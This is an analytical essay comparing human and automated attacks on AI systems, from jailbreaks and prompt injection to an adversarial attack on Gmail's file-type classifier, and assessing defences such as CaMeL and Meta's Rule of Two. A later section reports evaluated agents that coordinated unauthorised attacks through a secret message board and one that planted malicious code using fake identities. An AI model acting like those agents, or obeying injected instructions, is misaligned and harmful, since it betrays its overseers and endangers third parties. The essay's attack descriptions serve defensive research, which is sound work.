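The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common, each pairing a task with a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69 per cent). This supports the view that people are still better at attacking language models, but the comparison favours people because a scenario counts as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it, while the search had a single run. If the results of two runs were independent, together they would break about 90 per cent of the scenarios. The true figure is probably lower, because a scenario that withstood the first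 run is more likely to withstand the second.

Comparing the search with individual participants is fairer. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. This comparison is still rough because people could decide how hard to try on each scenario.

Few submissions worked against the stronger models. In one GPT-5 Mini scenario with prompt sandwiching, only two or three in a thousand did. These rates don't measure skill, because some participants were beginners or submitted the same thing repeatedly, and the scoring rewarded people for shortening an injection that already worked. Still, the crowd failed a great many times in achieving its perfect record. An attacker who emails a company can't watch the assistant live or make thousands of free attempts.

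### Experts and algorithms on language models

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger human advantage. The researchers gave experienced red teamers 240 harmful requests and a plain chat window, without access to the model's weights or probabilities. Up to three people could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and another gradient-based attack, against the same defences, which were all built on a small Llama 3 model. They counted the automated side as successful if any of the six worked.

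The people still did better, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three defences that allowed a direct comparison. A successful jailbreak took them 13 to 17 minutes on average. However, each automated attack had to succeed with one message, while about 92 per cent of the people's successes took more than one turn. The study therefore tests the effect of using several messages as much as the effect of using people instead of programs. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that also takes several turns, because its code was not yet available.

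The testers were also specialists, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. Their attacks took little computing power but did require skill. They had more trouble when the task needed knowledge they lacked. For a model trained to forget dangerous biology, the researchers dropped the time limit and allowed 240 hours in total for 43 questions. The testers beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 points, but succeeded less often than they had on any of the ordinary requests.

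In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks on a simulated banking assistant. The experts submitted 2,894 injections, of which 386 worked on at least one model, or one success every 22 minutes at about $52 each. The researchers also ran two automated attacks. One used reinforcement learning to write a short suffix for a ready-made injection. In the other, an AI agent wrote whole injections, tested them and revised them.

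They then replayed the injections on every model. Out of the 42 banking tasks that the experts attempted, the number broken was:

| Model | Experts' injections only | Experts' and automated injections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 |

(The paper gives a total of 45 tasks for the combined figures, but its percentages for these four models match whole numbers only out of 42.)

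The automated attacks added 15 tasks on GPT-5.4 mini and none on the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The experts had an advantage on those two because only they had practised on them. The programs had optimised their injections against weaker models, and the researchers tried the results on the stronger ones without further work. The figure for Haiku also depends on its instructions. Haiku was instructed to act without asking for clarification, and the reported attacks all failed with the default instructions.

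The suffix experiment comes closest to isolating what optimisation contributes, because the injection was the same with and without the suffix. In a test where models read documents, the suffix raised the attack's success rate from 40.8 to 86.7 per cent on GPT-5.4 mini and from 10.2 to 22.4 per cent on Haiku. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the training process made 120 tries at each task and the fixed text got one. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues did not test how well the fixed text would do with 120 tries.

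In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), experts and a program built attacks from the same set of jailbreak techniques. The experts combined techniques by judgement, and the program combined them at random. The experts' attacks succeeded more often on every model, mostly because they left out techniques that had no effect or made the attacks less successful. But on the two most vulnerable models, Grok and Gemini, ranking subjects by how easy they were to attack gave nearly the same order for both approaches, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The experts were exploiting known weak points more efficiently. The random program is also a weak comparison because it doesn't learn from failed attacks.

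The most successful attack can even change between versions of one model. Against Anthropic's Fable 5, the TAP search succeeded about 5 per cent of the time, while a persuasive prompt sent once with no feedback succeeded 0.42 per cent of the time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that the persuasive prompt succeeded 7.63 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1, within one percentage point of TAP.

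### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

People can compete with algorithms at attacking language models because the input is language, which they already know how to use. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple gradient-based programs beat any human attacker against image classifiers. Some products contain image classifiers that users would never notice.

Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. A quick scan looks for known malicious files. A small neural network called Magika then helps identify the file's type, so that Gmail can send a PDF to a scanner that specialises in PDFs. Gmail was using the same Magika weights that Google had published for anyone to download. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, adapted GCG to change bytes in a file instead of words in a prompt. If Magika mistook a PDF for something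 else, the file would go to the wrong scanner.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. In a test on 1,130 files, changing five of those bytes fooled it 90 per cent of the time. But careless changes can break a file, and malware that won't open is useless, so the researchers changed only parts such as comments and internal names, where edits do no harm. On seven common file types, they fooled Magika 90 per cent of the time by changing 13 bytes, and 100 per cent of the time with no limit on the number.

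These are success rates against Magika alone. To get a malicious PDF through Gmail, the researchers also had to remove the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. They disguised the file from older identification tools and picked a sample that popular antivirus programs missed. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled. The file would still open normally on one version of Linux, but other recipients might have to restore the ending.

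This attack is the strongest evidence that a gradient-based method can get through a widely used product, though it also relied on several ordinary tricks. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues had Google's permission and sent the malware only to themselves. They argue that fooling Magika is easier than the usual approach of disguising malware from a specialised scanner, but they did not measure how long either would take a criminal.

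They then looked for a defence, starting with keeping the weights secret. When they retrained Magika from a different random starting point, ten-byte changes that fooled one copy fooled another only 35 per cent of the time. An attacker could regain most of the lost success rate by training several copies and finding changes that fooled all of them. Adversarial training helped against small changes but lowered accuracy on normal files, from 99 per cent to 97 for a version trained to resist ten-byte changes and to below 90 for one trained to resist 15-byte changes.

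The final design scrambles the file with a secret key before the model reads it. It splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard cipher, to each. Someone without the key can't predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input. More rounds would hide the changes better but would also destroy the patterns the model needs to recognise a file type. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has put the design into Gmail.

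The defence works by denying the attacker a useful copy of the model. An attacker who obtained the key and weights could still fool the model, as could one able to send the real system a very large number of test files.

### Optimising against Gemini

Labunets and colleagues started with ordinary written injections from a published benchmark and searched for extra text to put around each one, using Google's fine-tuning service to score each attempt. They report success rates between 65 and 82 per cent on Gemini models, and attacks developed on one Gemini model often worked on another.

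An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer and nothing else. Gemini sometimes told the user about unusual instructions, for example by explaining that a comment in the code was overriding the real result. Optimisation therefore helped both to produce the chosen answer and to stop Gemini from revealing the attack.

Google's fix, like Gmail's, reduced what an attacker could learn. Google stopped customers from setting a tiny learning rate. It also required them to submit examples in batches of at least four, so they could no longer match a score to a single input.

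### What the attacker can see

The advantage of optimising an attack depends on the kind of model and on how much of it the attacker can reach.

Gradients are most useful against a classifier whose weights the attacker has. An attacker is unlikely to find the right five bytes out of 1,536 by hand. Simple attacks on such products may still be common because they are easier to think of or need less expertise, but nothing in the Gmail results suggests they work better. Having the weights makes less difference with a language model, since reinforcement learning did as well as GCG on the one defence tested against both.

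When attackers can query a language model freely but have no other access to it, the best results come from experts or programs that can try something, see what happened and adjust. Fixed text copied from a benchmark did far worse. Handcrafted attacks can therefore be as effective as optimised ones in this setting, but the ones that matched the algorithms came from skilled people with good feedback. These attacks cost only $52 per success but were not easy to produce.

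Network intrusion detection systems watch a company's traffic for signs of an attack and alert its staff. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that an outsider can't optimise an attack against such a system because they see neither its scores nor its verdicts. The attacker also can't adjust the model's inputs directly. They have to alter real network packets, from which the detector calculates features such as the largest packet size, and the altered traffic must still carry out the attack. In their experiments, regularly retraining a detector on recent traffic also made gradient-based attacks less effective, even when the training data included no such attacks.

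That leaves an outsider with random changes, which give inconsistent results, or with a substitute model trained on similar traffic. The obstacle is lack of access, as the detectors themselves are not especially robust. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the same researchers, elShehaby and Matrawy, gave themselves full access and tested about 2,200 configurations. Under large changes, attacks succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time against their recommended design, a small network with few input features, and more than 50 per cent of the time against larger networks with adversarial training. But they attribute part of the small network's resistance to vanishing gradients, which made many image defences look stronger than they were, so a better attack might do more damage. An attacker who could buy or download the same detector could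 look for such an attack.

The outsider who emails a company's assistant is in a similar position, except that they can practise on other language models first. Optimised text has transferred poorly in these conditions. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes tests on agents that combined various models with the software used in real products. In many of the combinations, GCG suffixes and the output of two other automated methods, all transferred from elsewhere, did worse than the forbidden request alone, probably because strange text makes a model more likely to refuse. Role-play and other disguises worked better, so an attacker who gets one blind attempt has good reason to write in plain language, even if computing costs them nothing.

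## Whether cheap attacks will go on working

Handwritten attacks may work as often as they do because AI products are new and many are poorly defended. If so, these attacks should take more work as defences improve, and against some targets they already do. But AI has also made expertise easier for attackers to get, including some that only specialists had two years ago.

### Jailbreaks that take longer to find

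The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier model to help with biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. With the later model, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

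In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies attributed the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Companies also divided their effort unevenly. One model withstood the team's attacks for about five hours on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful topics.

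Cybersecurity has since received more attention. In 2026 AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That is much longer than 10 minutes, but still less than a day's work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

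Anthropic's Fable 5, which has classifiers (smaller models that screen each conversation and block dangerous requests), did better. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. If such a group found a universal jailbreak every 330 hours on average, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, so the true average is probably longer. This can't be compared directly with AISI's six or seven hours, because AISI's testers are specialists, unlike many bounty hunters.

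*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI searched for these with a program that combines known jailbreak techniques. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyber attacks alone, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's program but little expertise. Someone starting from nothing would pay more, and a specialist might pay less.

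In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

The price of jailbreaking the strongest model may not matter much to a criminal who wants help attacking someone else. If Grok can do the job, they can jailbreak it for $24 and ignore Fable 5. Strong safeguards on one model therefore protect the public only to the extent that the model can do things its poorly defended rivals can't.

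Classifiers that block attacks also inconvenience honest users. In June 2026 Amazon researchers used prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, to leave a margin for error. A wide margin is easier to justify for biological weapons, which few customers ask about, than for software flaws, which programmers look for every day.

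### Agents that read strangers' text

A filter can detect a request about weapons by its subject, but prompt injections often ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an invoice. That is a normal task when an employee requests it, so the defence has to determine who gave the instruction.

Models have improved at this too. The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark built from attacks that people submitted in its contests. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's safety tests, an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0 per cent chance of success on this benchmark, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 per cent. A later Anthropic system card gives 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1. The best result from another developer was 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent.

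The later card also raises the figure for Opus 5 from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks in the meantime. Anthropic had also changed the test by letting its classifiers pass some requests to an older model, but it found that this did not make Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 easier to attack on this benchmark. The new scenarios and attacks are therefore more likely to explain the rise, which suggests that a model's resistance to older injections is a less reliable guide to how well it will resist new ones.

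A low success rate also doesn't make an attack unprofitable if sending it costs nothing. A single attempt on Fable 5.1 worked 0.1 per cent of the time. Someone who emailed 1,000 companies whose assistants were equally resistant could expect one success, if the attempts were independent and as good as those in the benchmark. A thief who wanted one particular company's invoices would find that rate much more discouraging.

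Attacks that adapt to the model have kept up much better than fixed ones. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to inject instructions into Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed. Later system cards use Shade, a Gray Swan attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It later built a stronger version by training for longer on more varied attacks. The share of attempts that succeeded was:

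| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with injection detectors on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Even with the detectors on, the stronger version of the attack succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios on every model. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because a real attacker could not train on the exact scenario they planned to attack and would risk detection by trying 200 times. Still, the models had barely changed between the two columns of results, which differed mainly in how much optimisation went into the attack.

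Fable 5.1's figures arose because a safeguard against jailbreaks made the product easier to attack by prompt injection. The safeguard, a misuse classifier, often mislabeled the coding tasks as hacking and passed them to Opus 4.8, an older model. Every successful attack by the stronger version of Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success.

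Attacks succeed less often where Anthropic adds more layers of defence. Without extra safeguards, professional testers' attacks on browser agents succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7 per cent against Opus 5. When Anthropic turned on a detector for incoming text and another for dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

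Companies that build their own products on these models don't necessarily get the same protection. Reco, a security vendor, tested Fable 5 in a sales agent and planted a fake internal note in a customer record. The agent had instructions never to obey text in such records, but it read the note and searched for another company's deals. One vendor demonstration doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a handwritten injection could still work on a model with excellent benchmark scores.

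### Machines that write the attack

AI agents can now do much of the work that made optimised attacks expensive. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) describes a group of agents that search for injections together and share notes on what they have tried. More capable models were much better at coordinating this way, so the method should improve as models do.

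The agents in *Claudini* wrote gradient-based algorithms. Their best one succeeded on up to 80 per cent of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open safety model, compared with less than 50 per cent for existing methods. Against SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it succeeded every time, compared with 82 per cent of the time for the best earlier automated method. The agents developed the algorithms on a task unrelated to prompt injection.

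NVIDIA gave the clearest figures on cost in an August 2026 Black Hat talk, *Cost-Effective, Private, Frontier-Grade*. Its researchers built a system that attacks the kind of agents other companies build, as a tester would. It asks the agent what tools it has, plans an attack on one of them, checks whether the attack worked and revises it if not. Large commercial models do this well but increasingly refuse to, so the team trained a small open model, Nemotron Nano, on about 5,000 examples of successful attacks. The training took less than an hour on one machine.

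The team tested the result on 30 agents and measured the share of vulnerable tools that each attacking model exploited. The small model's score rose from 52.4 to 66.1 per cent, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 68.2 per cent and above GPT-5.2's 63.1 per cent. Scanning one agent cost about $0.69 on average with a leading commercial model and less than one cent with an open model of this size. Those figures exclude the researchers' time, which was probably the largest expense. NVIDIA built the system so that companies could test their own agents, but a criminal with a similar model would pay the same running costs.

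AI is improving just as quickly at finding and exploiting conventional flaws. AISI tests models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* points out that no defenders were watching the network, and an alert security team might have stopped both models.

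In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier it had estimated eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Those tests limited how much text a model could process. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer work out how long a task would have to be for them to fail. This ability extends beyond the most expensive models. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well, though it needed more guidance from its user.

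Agents have also attacked real organisations without any criminal telling them to. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure that agents it was evaluating had coordinated attacks on the AI model host Hugging Face and on OpenAI's own infrastructure. In AISI's own tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes one agent that tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The project rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards, a setup that ordinary customers would not have had but a criminal running an open model would.

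### Cheap without being simple

Until recently, an attack that needed an expert usually cost a lot, because experts are scarce. With NVIDIA's system, an attack can be low-cost without being simple. It may involve several rounds of planning and a detailed understanding of the target's tools, but it costs less than a dollar, and the person who starts it needs to know very little.

The argument that attackers choose the cheapest method that works still holds after this change, but it no longer implies that they will write their prompts by hand. A company that has blocked familiar handwritten injections can no longer assume that attackers will find it too expensive to hire someone who can write better ones.

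Cheap expertise also weakens Herley's point that attackers can't afford to study 10,000 potential victims to find the one worth attacking. Scanning 10,000 agents would cost $6,900 at $0.69 each, or $70 at $0.007 each. The attacker would still need access to the agents, which many companies limit to their own staff. But where an agent is open to the public, a method that used to need work on each victim starts to behave like one that scales.

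Complicated jailbreaks used to have another disadvantage, because a jailbroken model often gave worse answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1 per cent of its performance on average, but the most capable models lost almost none under the most advanced jailbreaks. An attacker who uses an advanced jailbreak on one of those models now gets nearly all of its capability.

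Fabian expects ransomware groups and others who attack in bulk to adopt AI agents first, since they value speed and can tolerate mistakes. Groups that pursue a single chosen target have more to lose, because an unpredictable agent could draw attention and get them caught, or lose access that took months to gain. Automated attacks may therefore become common among ordinary criminals before they do among the most skilled attackers.

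Defenders can use the same tools. A company knows its own systems and can search them before an attacker does. AISI's engineers, for example, have used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform. Whether this favours defence depends on how quickly companies fix what they find. If an AI reports a thousand flaws to a team that can repair ten a week, the team will need about two years to fix them all.

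### What open weights change

AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In August 2026, Fabian expected open models to match the cyber abilities of that month's leading models within six to twelve months.

Someone who wants a model's help with a crime doesn't need a jailbreak if the model's weights are open. They can cheaply remove its training to refuse and switch off any filter around it, and the developer can't take back or repair a copy already on someone else's computer. So the fact that Fable 5 is getting harder to jailbreak matters only while it can do things that open models can't. AISI calls this period, which gives defenders time to prepare, an adaptation buffer.

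Open weights also give attackers gradients for any product built on them, and for the filter around a closed model if the filter's weights are open. Both defences that *Claudini*'s algorithms beat so badly were open models.

The attacker still has to find out or guess which model the product uses. They also lack the company's private instructions, and any further training will have made the company's copy slightly different from the public one. These are much smaller obstacles than having no related model, especially now that agents can write the optimisation code. But the attacker has no reason to overcome them if the assistant also obeys a note in white text, or if anyone on the network can use it.

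If open models continue to catch up, more companies may build on them to save money or keep their data private. The share of products exposed to gradient-based attacks would then grow even if nobody discovered a better attack.

### Predictions that could fail

The product red teams' position implies that most breaches will continue to start with missing permissions, exposed passwords and code that runs without isolation. Companies are giving agents more access every year, and attackers' agents are good at finding such mistakes. NVIDIA already sees newer models resist manipulation better, but still finds products that fail for the same old reasons. The position would look weaker if investigators began to find that attackers had used optimised inputs to breach companies that had properly restricted access, isolated their agents and protected their credentials. One such breach would be an exception,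 but several in a year would suggest that these protections were no longer enough.

The economic position predicts that attackers will change methods when prices change. Almost any attack can look like the cheapest option once it has happened, so unless someone measures the prices first, the theory could be made to fit any outcome. FAR.AI's figures make a test possible for jailbreaks. If criminals respond to cost, those who need only what every leading model can do should move towards Grok and Gemini and away from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Reports that they kept attacking the models that cost more to jailbreak, for the same help, would count against the theory. So would reports that criminals stuck with failing handwritten prompts long after a cheap program offered better ones, unless they hadn't heard of it.

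Researchers who study worst-case attacks expect real attackers to adopt methods now found mainly in laboratories as easier ones stop working. Davies expects attacks to become more complex wherever determined people face improving defences. This should show up first in products that already block nearly all handwritten attacks. Their owners could look for accounts that send hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, or for injections that work on the first try and match no known attack. If neither appeared in well-monitored products for several years, while handwritten attacks on them kept failing, the forecast would look doubtful.

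A defence that held up against skilled attackers who knew its design would challenge the same researchers' pessimism about robustness. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes how Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who has worked on robustness for a decade, became somewhat less pessimistic. He had doubted that developers could stop people from using AI to cause mass harm, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's results on weapons, and new ways of monitoring what models do, have made him relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse. His optimism concerns dangerous knowledge, where a company can block a whole subject. No one has shown comparable results for an assistant that has to read a stranger's email and decide which parts to act on.

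## What each line of defensive research would stop

People who accept that attackers mostly use simple methods often draw a conclusion about what researchers should work on. Written out as an argument, it goes:

1. Most breaches of AI products start with simple means.
2. Research effort should follow the frequency of attacks.
3. Research on resisting gradient-based attacks should therefore shrink.

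The first premise is probably true, although breach records alone can't establish it. The second is weaker because an attack's frequency doesn't measure how much harm it does or how far research could reduce that harm. In IBM's survey, for example, prompt injection incidents cost more on average than other breaches.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 breaches a year start with missing permission checks and 20 with prompt injection, and that all do equal damage. Engineers already know how to write a permission check, so a year of new research on the subject might prevent one of the 80. A defence that halved successful injections would prevent ten of the 20. Researchers would then do more good by studying prompt injection, while companies spent money on finding and fixing missing permission checks. Meta could close the gap in Instagram's password resets with a working address check,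 but prompt injection has no such fix. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs".

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would need more support. Researchers also compute gradients to measure and train models, which can be worthwhile even if no criminal ever does so. Some defences stop an injection however the attacker found the wording. It therefore makes sense to compare lines of research by which attacks each would stop and what it would cost.

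### Designs that limit a deceived model

Some researchers assume that injections will sometimes fool the model, and look for ways to limit what the attacker gains. The best-known result is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request like this one: "Find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting." CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

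1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the last email, extracts an address from it and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
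4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. This address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that someone wrote in advance. If the address is on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

An injection in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. If an employee asks the company assistant only for a summary of the morning's emails, the program has no command for sending anything, so the outsider can't get the invoice, whether they wrote the injection in five minutes or optimised it for a week.

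The last two steps fix a weakness in a design Willison proposed in 2023, which also used two models but did not track the data. In that design, an injection could get the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the reminder, or a confidential document, would go to the attacker.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with CaMeL's policy checks turned off, attacks that tampered with data succeeded in 138 of 141 trials on one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but CaMeL also completed far fewer of the users' tasks. Two other attacks succeeded without the checks because the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that carried out any instructions in the file, which gave the file's author control.

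Requests like that are a problem for other defences too. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on simulated assistants, first with a fixed injection and then with an adaptive attack in which Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the injection six times, given only each version's success rate. PIGuard, the trained filter that Nasr and colleagues had also tested, blocked every fixed injection on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28 per cent of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attack succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time when the user had spelled out the task, and 54.2 per cent when the user had left the choice of action to the content, as with a to-do list, where an injection can look like another item.

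CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in these tests. No attack got past it in the banking and workplace-chat tasks, and at most about 5 per cent did in the travel tasks. Some of those may not have been real failures, since *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an earlier travel test in which the assistant only quoted a hotel review and the scoring program counted the quotation as an attack.

### What the protection costs

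CaMeL also reduced the assistants' usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. *CapLite* (2026), which presents a leaner design for small models, reports that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an assistant with no defence. CapLite let through none and used 17,100. While under attack, assistants with either defence completed fewer than 30 per cent of their users' tasks. Assistants with Progent, which restricts tools less strictly, completed 40.6 per cent, but Progent let 676 attacks through.

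CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that it took an average of 81.7 seconds per task in a test of 200 tasks, compared with 6.3 seconds for the undefended assistant. The paper's own defense, also called ToolFence, took 10.3 seconds because it has a model review an action only when the action falls outside the expected plan.

Someone also has to describe what each tool returns, because the planning model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this a modest, one-time job. The policies need more upkeep. If they are too strict, the assistant keeps asking for permission, and Willison worries that tired users will approve everything.

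Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, since the planning model can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a branch for every situation it could foresee. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for simpler assistants that use tools such as email. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 28 per cent on the first try and 57 per cent within five tries. It used 1.88 times as many tokens.

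Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack their own design. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan already included closing cookie notices. In another version, they used gradients to alter the advertisement's pixels. The model that read the screen then output the wrong location with a plausible explanation, and a second model that checked the answer failed to detect the error. An attacker can still use gradients against a system that blocks every injected command, but only to choose among actions already in the plan.

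### Simpler patterns and a rule of thumb

CaMeL is one of a family of designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that after a model reads untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
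| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing by planting text in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model settles its list of actions before it reads outside content | Change details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the planted document misjudged |
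| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside content | Change what the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside content, as in CaMeL | Change data, unless a policy prevents it |
| Context minimisation | The product removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

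The map-reduce pattern suits tasks such as having an assistant find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can pass as an invoice and reach the accounts department, but it can't make the assistant send other files to a stranger.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by planning its actions in advance, because a stranger's message should rarely decide what it does next. The remaining danger is that when an employee asks the assistant to answer an attacker's email, a hidden instruction in that email could make it look up confidential information and add it to the reply in invisible characters. The employee could miss these even after checking the draft carefully.

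Meta's Rule of Two is easier to apply, since a developer can check it before writing any code. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The company assistant has all three properties. Its owner could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or limit the addresses it can write to. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions or another reliable check to be in place. Meta's own Instagram assistant took requests from strangers, had access to accounts and sent out reset links, so it needed such a check. The check on the email address failed less than six months after Meta published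 the rule.

The rule is meant to prevent the worst results of an injection, but Meta acknowledges that a false statement in a summary could still get through. Human approval is also less dependable than it sounds, as Microsoft's red team found when it tested agents.

### Permissions, sandboxes and blocked connections

The controls that red teams recommend most are deterministic, and most of them are older than language models. If the assistant can open only the files that the person asking may open, an employee without access to salary files can't use it to find out what the directors earn. A sandbox isolates the code the model writes and keeps it from taking over the server. Allowing outgoing connections only to approved addresses stops the code from sending data to an attacker.

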